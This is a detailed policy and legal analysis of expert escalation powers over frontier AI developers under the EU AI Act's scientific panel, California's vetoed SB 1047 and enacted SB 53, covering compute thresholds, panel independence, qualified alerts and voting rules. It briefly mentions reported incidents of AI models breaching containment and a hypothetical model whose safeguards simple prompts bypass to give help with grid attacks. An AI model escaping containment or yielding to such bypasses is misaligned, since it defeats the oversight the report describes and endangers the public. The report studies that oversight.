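# Expert panels with formal escalation powers in frontier AI laws: the EU scientific panel and California's SB 1047 and SB 53

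## What does it mean for experts to have a formal escalation power over AI developers?

Frontier AI laws regulate the most capable AI models, which take the most computing power to train. Some of these laws, and some bills that never became law, give outside experts a formal role when they think a model is dangerous or a rule is wrong. One such role is an escalation power, which is a legal right to raise a concern with a deciding authority in a form that the authority must deal with. The European Union's AI Act gives this power to a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who can warn the regulator about a particular model. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have created an expert board with a different power, to approve or block regulations. SB 53, which the governor signed a year later, has no expert board.

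All three texts leave the first judgement about safety to the company that builds the model. Under SB 53, for example, a large developer writes its own safety framework, sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and reviews its own safeguards when it decides whether to release a model, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. This is a reasonable place to start because the developer has the model, the test results and the engineers who understand both, but it also has a commercial interest in releasing the model, and its tests can miss things.

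Suppose a developer announces that its new model is safe enough to release, but several independent researchers who have studied the model think its safeguards against helping with cyberattacks are too easy to get around. The developer reads their argument and is not persuaded. Someone has to decide who is right, or at least what happens to the model in the meantime. If the researchers have no legal role, they can publish their findings or write to a regulator, but the regulator does not have to reply.

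In November 2026 the European Commission reported, in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, that the EU's scientific panel had contributed questions to formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents of loss of control, including any in which models had breached containment. The panel was helping with the regulator's own inquiry. An escalation power goes further because it lets the experts act first.

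### Four kinds of expert power

A law can let experts give advice that the authority may ignore, escalate a concern that the authority must process, approve or block a rule, or decide about a model. The three laws supply an example of each, although in two of the examples the power belongs to a government body:

- Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and the Legislature may ignore the recommendations.
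- Under the EU AI Act, the scientific panel can send the regulator a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a model, which the regulator must process within two weeks.
- Under SB 1047, as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces it, regulations and guidance would have needed the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models before taking effect.
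- Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's official text, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

None of the three laws lets experts decide what happens to a model. In the EU, the Commission decides. Under SB 1047, a court would have decided, because California's Attorney General could have sued a developer and asked for an order to stop.

One way to distinguish advisory, escalation and approval powers is by what happens when someone does nothing. An authority that ignores advice breaks no rule, but one that ignores an escalated concern breaches its response duty, which is whatever the law requires it to do once a concern arrives, and by when. If experts have an approval power, a rule cannot take effect until they consent, so they can block it by doing nothing.

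An expert body that is called advisory can also have a formal power to escalate. The European Commission describes the scientific panel as an "expert advisory body", and Article 68 of the AI Act, as reproduced on the site of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives it the general task of advising and supporting the regulator. But the panel can also issue alerts, which have a different legal effect from ordinary opinions. If most members believed that a model belonged in the Act's highest risk class, although its developer had not said so, they could say this in an ordinary opinion. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which contains the panel's working rules, would then require the panel's secretariat to publish the opinion unless it contained trade secrets or similar material, but no deadline for a reply would start to run. If a majority of the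 members adopted the same reasoning as a qualified alert, the regulator would have to evaluate it and then either take measures or close the alert.

When experts issue an alert, the regulator must process their concern, but it can lawfully disagree with them, close the alert and take no action on the model. An escalation power therefore gives experts power over the regulator's agenda and affects the developer only indirectly. The developer has no duty to the experts, and it has to respond only if the regulator then uses its own powers.

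### Five questions to ask of each law

Two laws that both involve independent experts can work very differently in practice, depending on who can start the process, what evidence they need, who must answer and by when, who decides, and who can review the decision.

It is hard to say which law is more open to outside concerns without considering both who can raise them and who must respond. Under SB 53, any member of the public can report a serious AI incident to the state, but the office that receives the report does not have to review it. The EU's scientific panel faces a much higher bar, since a majority of its members must agree to an alert, but the recipient must respond to it.

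The developer holds most of the evidence about whether a model is dangerous, so experts who can see only published material may have good grounds for suspicion and still be unable to show that it is. A law can let experts demand documents themselves or require them to ask someone else to do so. In the EU, the panel can ask the regulator to send a developer a request for information, which is a formal demand for documents or answers, but the regulator decides whether to send it.

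The last two questions are about the final say, which is the power to make a decision that no other body in the scheme, except a court, can change. Courts are treated separately because they normally examine whether an authority acted lawfully, not whether a model is safe. A body can have a strong right to be heard without any share in the final say, and the reverse is also possible. For example, SB 1047 would have given its expert board a veto over regulations, but the bill contains no procedure for the board to raise an alarm about a particular model.

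### The three laws and the offices behind them

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and its obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply in 2025. The Act uses that term for models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Nobody could enforce these obligations for the first year. The Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only on 2 August 2026, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) states that the fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's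 first requests for information*.

Three EU bodies appear alongside the scientific panel:

- The European Commission is the EU's executive. National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* sets out.
- The AI Office is the department through which the Commission does this work. It is not a separate agency, and under the definition in SpringLex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, any reference in the Act to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission.
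- The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states. The AI Office must inform it before acting on an alert.

California's Legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He then convened a working group of experts on frontier AI policy, which published its final report in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047, wrote SB 53 to put the report's recommendations into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, calls the bill narrower than its predecessor and describes its approach as "light-touch", with transparency as the main tool. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

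Three California offices matter here:

- The Attorney General is the state's chief law officer. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties in SB 53, and SB 1047 would also have relied on the Attorney General for enforcement.
- The Government Operations Agency is the state agency that would have written SB 1047's regulations and housed the Board of Frontier Models.
- The Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, which is SB 53's term for the serious events that a frontier developer must report, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury.

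### Which models the laws reach

An expert body can use its powers only over the models that its law covers. All three laws determine which models they cover mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is only a rough measure of capability, but a developer can estimate it before training is finished.

The EU uses two thresholds for the amount of computation used in training. As a guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations (a one followed by 23 zeros) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The second threshold is a hundred times higher and matters more for the scientific panel. Under *Article 51*, in the Commission's consolidated text, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high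 impact capabilities" and therefore counts as a model with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission explains in a set of questions and answers that this threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far. When it published that explanation, it put the cost of training at this scale in the tens of millions.

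The Act allows for the presumption to be wrong in both directions. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, describes how a provider above the threshold can try to show that its model does not present a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert. An alert can therefore help bring a model under the stricter rules, as well as warn about one that they already cover.

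California set its computing threshold ten times higher than the EU's and added financial tests. SB 1047 applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations to train, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on additional data, created another covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. SB 53 keeps the 10^26 threshold and counts later fine-tuning towards it, but has no cost test. Every developer above the threshold has some duties, but the heavier ones apply only to companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In July 2025 the proposed revenue figure was $100 million. Legislators raised it later that summer to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly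 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enforceable for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Signed 29 September 2025 |
| Training compute | Above 10^25 operations (presumption of systemic risk) | Above 10^26, or at least 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune a covered model | Above 10^26, including later fine-tuning |
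| Money test | None | Computing cost above $100 million, or above $10 million for fine-tuning | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties only |
| Way in for a model below the line | Commission decision about that model | New general threshold set by regulation | New legislation |

The differences matter most for models near the thresholds. Take a start-up with $50 million in revenue that spends $60 million on computing power to train a model from scratch with 2 × 10^26 operations. The EU would presume that the model carries systemic risk. SB 1047 would not have covered the model, because training it cost too little. SB 53 covers it, but the start-up has only the lighter duties. If the start-up used 5 × 10^25 operations, only the EU's rules for systemic risk would apply.

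Thresholds of this kind were central to the veto. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. This is a fair objection to any fixed threshold, including the one in SB 53. The Legislature accepted in SB 53's opening findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need further legislation. The EU's power to designate individual models addresses the problem more directly, provided that someone notices when a small model is dangerous.

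The three measures also differ in how much influence they give experts over the thresholds as technology changes. In the EU, the Commission must amend the thresholds when they no longer reflect the state of the art, and the scientific panel can advise it on classification. SB 1047 would have required the Government Operations Agency to revise the compute thresholds every year from 2027, with the Board of Frontier Models approving each revision. An early draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power before the bill passed. Under the final law, the Department of Technology makes recommendations, but only the Legislature can change the thresholds.

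## Who sits on the EU scientific panel, and how independent is it?

The scientific panel warns the Commission about AI developers' products, so its members need to be independent of both the Commission and the developers. A member who relies on a developer for income might hesitate to support an alert about that developer's model, and one who relies on the Commission might hesitate to raise a concern that the AI Office would rather not deal with. The rules cover independence from developers in much more detail than independence from the Commission.

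### How the Commission chooses members

For each term, the Commission consults the AI Board and then decides how many experts the panel will have, up to a maximum of 60. It selects them through an open call and appoints them for renewable two-year terms. According to the recitals of Implementing Regulation 2025/454, the maximum is meant to let the panel work effectively while covering a range of expertise, and the Commission will reconsider the number in light of experience.

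The panel should have between one and three nationals of each EU member state and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which take part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). Nationals of these 30 countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel. The Commission can leave a country out if no applicant from it meets the criteria, or if including one would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. When two candidates are equally qualified, it must prefer the one from the under-represented gender. Qualified applicants who are not selected go on a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace members who leave.

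The European Commission opened the first call for panel members on 16 June 2025, as it announced in *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), and closed it on 14 September. Its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) offered 60 places. Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of scientific impact, and expertise in at least one of eight fields. The fields included model evaluation, cyberattacks, the measurement of training compute, and risks that emerge from a model's own tendencies, such as deceptive behaviour.

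Hundreds of people applied to join the panel, according to *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025). Zenner, who runs the office of a member of the European Parliament but was writing in a personal capacity, disliked the national quotas. Member states had to approve the implementing regulation, and he argued that they had used that power to restrict the Commission's choice. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply someone ready to work on the most advanced models, and he urged the Commission to use its exception to the quotas. He also wanted more people who had tested models from outside the leading companies, and more members in their twenties and thirties.

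The Commission justifies the quotas as a way to achieve fair geographical representation. Member states also have a practical interest in who sits on the panel, because their national authorities can ask it for help enforcing the AI Act.

### The 60 experts appointed in June 2026

On 1 June 2026, more than eight months after applications closed, the European Commission announced the appointments in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Commission's published list of members includes 49 nationals of EU and EEA countries, one more than the minimum for a panel of 60. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States have two members each, and Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine have one each. All 27 EU member states have at least one national on the panel, so the Commission did not use its exception against any of them. Seven member states have the maximum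 of three, and Liechtenstein is the only EEA country with none.

Members often work outside their country of nationality. The Chinese, Egyptian and Ukrainian members are all at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is Irish but is a professor at Cambridge in the UK, which has left the EU. Two more members, one Spanish and one Italian, are at the same Cambridge centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and another two were formerly at the University of Cambridge. The rules limit how many members can share a nationality, but not how many can come from one institution.

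Most members work in universities and other academic institutions. The rest come from organisations linked to the public sector, independent research groups and civil society. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, counts ten of its affiliates on the panel, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026), an American non-profit, counts one of its research scientists. Both organisations welcomed the appointments, as did the Medical University of Vienna in *Matthias Samwald appointed to the EU AI Act’s scientific panel* (2026). Each was congratulating its own people, so their praise does little to show whether the panel is independent.

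Members of the scientific panel sit in a personal capacity. They are not supposed to represent anyone, and they cannot delegate their work to colleagues. Their employers do not always describe the role that way. TECNALIA, an applied research centre, announced that it had secured "representation" on both the panel and the Advisory Forum. The word fits only the forum, a separate body that brings together industry, civil society and academia to advise on the Act more broadly.

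### Independence from AI developers

The implementing regulation bars members, during their term, from being employed by an AI provider or having a contract with one, where this could affect their independence. The ban covers providers of any AI system, as well as the companies behind the most capable models. The call for applications was stricter on paper, because it ruled out any contractual relationship with a provider, whether or not it could affect independence. Read literally, that would exclude a professor who pays for a chatbot subscription. The regulation's qualification is therefore sensible, but it leaves the Commission to judge which contracts could affect a member's independence.

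Neither text bars people who used to work for a developer. Someone who left a developer's staff shortly before applying could join the panel, but would have to declare the job. The declaration form covers the previous five years and asks about:

- employment, consultancy, legal representation and unpaid posts;
- seats on decision-making or scientific advisory bodies;
- grants and other research support, including support for the applicant's institution;
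- expert opinions or testimony given on behalf of an organisation.

Applicants must also declare on the form any current shareholdings worth more than €10,000 in one company or carrying at least 5% of its votes, any patents and other intellectual property, and the interests of their spouses, children and parents. An applicant who leaves the form incomplete is not eligible. The Commission publishes members' declarations on its website while they serve, but takes technical steps to keep the forms out of search results.

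Applicants who declare an interest can still be appointed. Under the guidance attached to the call, Commission officials decide whether the interest could compromise the person's independence, or could reasonably appear to. If so, they can refuse to appoint the applicant, or appoint them with restrictions. A restricted member may have to stay out of certain meetings, take no part in drafting an opinion, or abstain from a vote. An alert needs a majority of the panel's members. If the panel counts that majority across all 60 members, abstaining has the same effect as voting against the alert.

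Independence is hardest to judge for members whose organisations test models for the companies that build them. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the panel's three German members, co-founded Apollo Research, which does such testing. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* states that the organisation receives fair market value for this work, refuses any payment that depends on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from organisations whose models it evaluates. Apollo also removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation concerned.

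These are reasonable precautions, but they were written to protect Apollo's evaluations, not for the panel. The panel's own rules do not mention evaluators as a separate category. The ban on personal contracts does not clearly apply to the founder of an evaluation company, because the developer's paid contract is with the company. The general rules on declarations and restrictions apply instead. The form asks applicants about their employers and anything else that could seem to undermine their independence, so it should reveal evaluation fees. The Commission can then keep the member from working on a customer's model, and it must consider possible conflicts whenever it assigns a task.

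A drawback of this approach is that the people who have tested a model most closely may have to stand aside when the panel discusses it. The AI Office faces a similar difficulty outside the panel. It held a workshop on who should count as a qualified and independent outside evaluator, and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

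Civil society groups had pressed for a stricter approach. Before the Commission drafted the panel's rules, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, sent it a letter titled *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024). ICCL argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly, and that in this environment the Commission could not successfully manage conflicts of interest and had to eliminate them. It also warned that if the panel is not objectively impartial, developers could challenge enforcement decisions in court and win, as it said had happened in a pharmaceuticals case in March 2024.

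The first draft of the rules went some way towards this position. ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) says the draft banned "financial or other interests" in AI providers and made the absence of conflicts of interest a selection criterion. ICCL praised that criterion and the inclusion of expertise in fundamental rights and equality, and asked the Commission to state that a conflict would make an applicant ineligible. *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) later reported significant changes to the provisions on conflicts of interest, among others. The final text keeps the expertise in fundamental rights but instead of tightening the conflict rules, it drops both the ban on financial interests and the selection criterion. A member can now hold shares in an AI company, but must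 declare them and follow any restrictions the Commission imposes.

Zenner took a more relaxed view than ICCL. He argued that many of the best people in the field have research grants, testing contracts or other links with industry, and that this need not be a problem if enough members have no such links and the panel is impartial as a group. The final rules are closer to his position. They probably give the panel more technical knowledge than a strict ban would have allowed, but they make its independence depend on how carefully Commission officials read the declarations and how firmly they impose restrictions.

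### Independence from the Commission and the AI Office

Article 68 of the AI Act forbids members to seek or take instructions from anyone, including the Commission, when they carry out the panel's tasks. But the Commission controls much of what the panel needs to function, beginning with its leadership. The panel recommends a chair and a vice-chair by majority vote, but the Commission appoints them, and the implementing regulation does not require it to follow the recommendation. For the first term, the members nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, and both were in office by November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Advisory Forum, by contrast, elected its own two co-chairs.

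Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can also dismiss members, but only if they have resigned or no longer meet the requirements on independence or confidentiality. An unwelcome alert is not a ground for dismissal. However, the AI Office, which receives the panel's alerts, can dismiss a member for breaking the independence rules, and the regulation does not provide for an appeal to a separate body. The call for applications added a vaguer ground, that a member can no longer contribute effectively to the panel's deliberations. Renewal may matter more in practice than dismissal, because the first members' terms end in mid-2028 and the regulation does not require the Commission to give reasons for not reappointing someone.

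The European Commission decides which members work on which tasks, after consulting the chair. It can appoint a rapporteur to lead a task, along with two contributors. The Commission chose this arrangement for flexibility, so that specialists can work on the subjects they know. It reported that at the panel's November 2026 meeting, the AI Office presented its priorities for scientific input and invited members to suggest their own topics "for discussion with the AI Office".

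The implementing regulation lets panel members decide at any time to prepare a qualified alert, or to begin other work, on their own initiative. This is probably the panel's most important protection against the regulator, which could otherwise avoid an alert by never asking for one.

The panel has no staff of its own. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly run its secretariat, which supports the panel's work, handles conflicts of interest and checks that members follow the rules of procedure. The panel can adopt those rules only on the secretariat's proposal and with its agreement. The rules cover voting, including votes by "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects. They can also add further steps for issuing an alert, so the AI Office helps to write the procedure by which the panel can alert it.

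The Commission must publish the panel's rules of procedure, so outsiders should eventually be able to see whether the rules make alerts easier or harder to issue. Its web page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, links to the members' declarations but does not mention rules of procedure. The Advisory Forum adopted its own rules later that month.

ICCL had also worried about the AI Office's power over the panel, because the draft set no deadline for the AI Office to process the panel's requests and did not require it to publish its decisions. The final text sets a two-week deadline but does not create the public record ICCL wanted. If the AI Office refuses to seek information from a developer on the panel's behalf, it must give its reasons to the panel and report regularly to the AI Board on such decisions.

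The AI Office also has a less visible influence over the panel through pay. Under Article 9 of the implementing regulation, the Commission pays members only when they act as rapporteur or contributor on a task the AI Office has requested. For the panel's other activities, it can reimburse travel and subsistence costs but cannot pay for members' time. Members who draft an alert on their own initiative therefore do so without pay. The work could be considerable, since they have to assemble evidence about a model, write a reasoned case and persuade a majority of the panel. A professor on a university salary may be able to fit this in, but a researcher at a small non-profit may need an employer willing to cover the time.

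The Commission explains in its recitals why members should receive adequate pay for requested tasks, but not why work on their own initiative should go unpaid. One argument for the rule is that it stops members from creating paid work for themselves and makes an alert harder to dismiss as self-interested. But it also gives members a financial reason to work on the AI Office's questions instead of their own, and an alert is most valuable when it concerns something the AI Office has not thought to ask about. A modest fixed fee for every member would have reduced that incentive without rewarding anyone for issuing more alerts.

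## How does the panel issue a qualified alert?

To issue a qualified alert, members of the scientific panel need a legal ground, a written case and the support of a majority of the panel. They can start work without permission, but they depend on the AI Office to get documents from the developer.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor general-purpose AI models from August 2025, during the year before it gained its full enforcement powers. But it did not appoint the panel until June 2026, ten months into that year.

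### The two grounds for an alert

Under *Article 90*, in the European Commission's official text, the panel may issue an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose AI model either:

- poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" (the risk ground), or
- meets the conditions in Article 51 for a model with systemic risk (the classification ground).

The Act does not define "reason to suspect". In ordinary language the phrase means much less than proof, and the purpose of an alert also suggests a low bar. According to *Recital 163* in the Act's explanatory preamble (European Commission text), alerts trigger follow-ups such as investigations, so it would make little sense to require an investigation's results before an alert. A shared hunch is still not enough, because the panel has to state its reasons in the alert.

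The risk ground has other requirements that may be harder to meet. The words "concrete identifiable" probably rule out an alert that AI models in general are becoming dangerous, because the panel has to connect a particular model to a particular kind of harm. "Union level" probably excludes problems that affect only a few users or one locality. The Act defines neither phrase, but it defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act. An unlikely harm can therefore count as a serious risk if it would be severe enough.

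Suppose several members test a widely available model and find that simple prompts get around its safeguards and produce detailed help with attacks on electricity grids. They would have to describe the weakness and the kind of attack it makes easier, and explain why the danger extends across the EU, but they would not have to show that anyone has attacked a grid.

To issue an alert on the classification ground, the panel needs reason to suspect only that the model is above the 10^25 threshold, or that it matches such models in capabilities or impact. It does not need evidence of danger. To decide whether a model below the threshold matches those above it, the Commission considers criteria such as the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the size of the training dataset and the number of registered users, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent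 Experts* (2026) explains. Panel members could build much of this case from public information, for example by estimating training compute from the number of chips a developer used and how long it ran them.

This ground is useful when a developer has not told the Commission about a qualifying model, or when nobody has noticed that the model qualifies. *Recital 113*, on Mishcon de Reya's site, describes both situations. But the ground is slightly circular if read literally. A model that qualifies only because its capabilities or impact are equivalent does not meet the conditions until the Commission decides that it does, so the panel could never suspect beforehand that the model meets them. Recital 163 avoids the problem by referring to criteria that "would lead to a classification", which is surely what the legislators meant.

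### What an alert must contain

Article 90 requires the panel to give reasons for the alert and to include at least:

- a point of contact at the model's provider;
- a description of the relevant facts and the panel's reasons;
- any other information that the panel considers relevant, including information it has gathered on its own initiative.

These requirements are modest. The panel does not have to show that the provider has broken the law, quantify the risk or recommend a remedy. It can rely on its members' own tests and on published research, without any documents from the provider.

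A very short alert could cause delay, because the AI Office can ask for more information and its two-week deadline does not start until it has a complete alert. The panel therefore has a reason to include more than the minimum, especially when the danger is urgent.

### Drafting an alert and holding hearings

The European Commission's implementing regulation sets no minimum number of members for starting an alert, so two members who share a concern could begin a draft and look for support later. This makes it easy to raise a problem while there is still little evidence, although most such drafts would presumably never reach a vote.

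Members can also seek evidence through a thematic hearing with "stakeholders", a term broad enough to include developers, outside researchers and civil society groups. If at least three members ask for a hearing, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one, but does not have to. The regulation does not give the panel power to make people attend or answer questions.

The regulation also requires a hearing's participants and conclusions to be published. That helps outsiders follow the panel's work, but it makes hearings a poor way to get information from a developer's employee who wants to speak in confidence. Publication could also reveal to the developer that the panel is considering an alert before members have agreed on one. Hearings probably work better for broad subjects, such as how to measure a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, than for an accusation about one company's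 product.

### Getting documents from a developer

Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the panel has to justify any request for information that it asks the Commission to send to a developer. The implementing regulation sets out the procedure:

1. The rapporteur leading a task obtains the backing of at least a third of the panel.
2. The rapporteur writes to the AI Office, stating the purpose of the request. The rapporteur must show that a refusal would prevent the task from going ahead, and that the panel is asking for no more than it needs.
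3. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking into account the need to protect trade secrets. It has two weeks from receiving a complete request, and if it refuses it must give reasons.
4. If the AI Office agrees, the Commission can send the developer a formal request. This sets a deadline and warns of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
5. The rapporteur promises to use the answers only for the stated purpose and describes how the group will keep them confidential. The AI Office then gives access, for a limited time, to the rapporteur and the two contributors.

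Officials have discretion at several points in this procedure. Under the regulation, the AI Office "may" prepare a decision for the Commission when it concludes that a request is necessary, but it doesn't have to. After the developer has answered, the AI Office can withhold the material from the panel if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality.

The two-week limit applies only to the AI Office's decision on the panel's request. The Commission sets the developer's deadline, and the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the formal request goes out. Members who believe a danger is urgent may do better to issue an alert with the evidence they already have.

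The better reading of the legislation is that the panel can use this procedure to seek documents for an alert, though the text should be clearer. The implementing regulation permits requests only for the panel's tasks under Article 68(3) of the Act, and Article 68 lists alerting the AI Office to possible systemic risks as one of those tasks. Recital 163 also supports this reading, since it describes alerts and then states that the panel should be able to seek information from providers for "those tasks". One reason for doubt is that the regulation's provision on hearings mentions Article 68(3) and Article 90 separately, which could suggest that alerts are not among the Article 68(3) tasks.

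Article 91 adds to the confusion by mistakenly referring to the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)", a paragraph that sets out the qualifications for members and contains no tasks. The mistake was still in the Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The implementing regulation cites the correct paragraph, so the error probably makes little difference.

The need for a rapporteur could cause more trouble. Members can start an alert on their own initiative, but only a rapporteur can ask for documents, and the Commission has no duty to appoint one. The regulation is inconsistent about who makes the appointment. Article 7 gives the job to the Commission, in consultation with the chair, while Article 15 refers to a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat, and the recitals name the chair and the secretariat together. All three versions involve officials, so the members behind an alert cannot simply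 choose a rapporteur from among themselves.

The low standard for alerts could also make it harder to justify a request for documents. The AI Office could argue that an alert requires only a reason to suspect a risk, so members either have enough to issue one already or have no grounds for the request. A rapporteur could answer that the panel must identify a concrete risk and that some risks show up only in a developer's internal tests. The rapporteur's argument seems stronger, because the request procedure would otherwise be of little use for the alerts that Recital 163 says it should support.

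Even if a request succeeds, only three panel members can read the answers, but a majority of all members must support the alert. The regulation does not specify how much the three can tell their colleagues. They might be able to report a conclusion, such as that the developer's tests do not support its safety claims, but confidentiality duties might prevent them from showing why. The other members would then have to decide how far to trust them.

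The procedure covers documents and information, but not access to the model. Under *Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can ask the developer for access to it, including its source code. The Commission can also appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation, but it must take a member off a current panel task if the evaluation could compromise their independence in that task. Because the Act presents a qualified alert as a reason to begin such an evaluation, the panel will often have to issue its alert before anyone examines the model this closely.

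Members have weaker rights when they contribute questions to the AI Office's own inquiries, as the European Commission reported they did for OpenAI and Anthropic. The implementing regulation provides access to answers that the Commission sought at the panel's request, but does not mention answers to questions that members contributed to the Office's inquiries.

### The vote

An alert requires a decision by at least a simple majority "of the members of the scientific panel". This most naturally means a majority of all members, not only of those who vote. With 60 members, 31 would have to support the alert. The recitals justify the requirement by citing the consequences an alert could have for the provider.

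The panel's rules of procedure should provide the details, but neither the European Commission's page on the panel nor its report on the meeting of 23 November 2026 mentions any. The rules could not lower the threshold below a simple majority, but they could perhaps require a larger one or make members discuss a draft at a meeting before voting.

The rules must also cover the silence procedure, which could make alerts easier or harder to issue. If silence counted as support, members who never opened the draft would help it pass. One member could force an ordinary vote if a single objection were enough to stop the procedure. The European Commission's rules for an earlier advisory group, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, included a similar safeguard with a higher threshold. That group could adopt opinions in writing, but the written procedure ended without a result if a majority of members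 asked to discuss the question at a meeting.

Members' silence would be a weak basis for an alert, because a developer that later challenged the Commission's measures in court could argue that a majority had never decided to issue it. A recorded vote with 31 members in favour would avoid that argument.

The panel can also correct, modify or withdraw an alert through the secure interface it uses to send one. The regulation does not specify how many members must agree to a change or withdrawal. This gap matters most for withdrawal, because a smaller group might be able to take back an alert that a majority had adopted.

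### What 25 convinced members can do

Suppose 25 of the panel's 60 members are convinced that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, 10 disagree, and the other 25 do not feel able to judge because they work in different fields. The table shows what support the 25 convinced members need for each step.

| Step | Members needed out of 60 | Who else has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Start drafting an alert | No minimum | Nobody |
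| Propose a hearing | 3 | The chair, who may ask the secretariat to organise it |
| Ask for a developer's documents | A rapporteur with the backing of 20 | The AI Office and the Commission |
| Adopt rules of procedure | 31 | The secretariat |
| Issue an alert | 31 | Nobody |

The 25 supporters can draft the alert, test the model if it is publicly available and propose a hearing. A request for documents needs only 20 supporters, but the Commission must have appointed a rapporteur who is willing to make it. If the AI Office agrees, the rapporteur and two contributors can look for evidence that might persuade the undecided members.

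If nobody changes their mind, the alert falls six votes short, even though more than twice as many members support it as oppose it. The 25 supporters can still write to the AI Office as individuals, or publish their own analysis as long as it reveals nothing confidential, but the AI Office has no duty to process either. The regulation does not prevent them from trying again with better evidence.

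Conflicts of interest could make the vote harder to win. If five members had to abstain because of links with the developer, the alert would still need 31 votes, or about 56% of the 55 people able to vote. Vacancies lower the number of votes needed because they reduce the number of members, but the panel would have to shrink to 49 before 25 votes were enough.

A majority requirement means that each alert has the support of at least 31 experts, which makes it difficult for the AI Office to dismiss. It also prevents a handful of members from using the procedure to pursue a company they dislike. But the panel deliberately brings together people from different fields, so only a few may understand a specialised danger well. If eight members were experts on a particular biological risk and all eight supported an alert, they would still need the support of 23 colleagues.

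A threshold of one third, as for document requests, would probably have been better for alerts. It would still require 20 experts to agree, and the AI Office could still close an alert it found unconvincing. The main drawback would be more time spent on weak alerts, which seems acceptable if it lets a well-informed minority make the regulator look at a serious risk.

### Which models an alert can cover

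Article 90 is inconsistent about which models it covers. Its two grounds for an alert refer to any general-purpose AI model, but it also requires each alert to include a contact at the provider of a model "with systemic risk". A strict reading of that requirement would limit alerts to models already classified as having systemic risk. That cannot be right for the classification ground, which exists to find models that should have that classification but do not.

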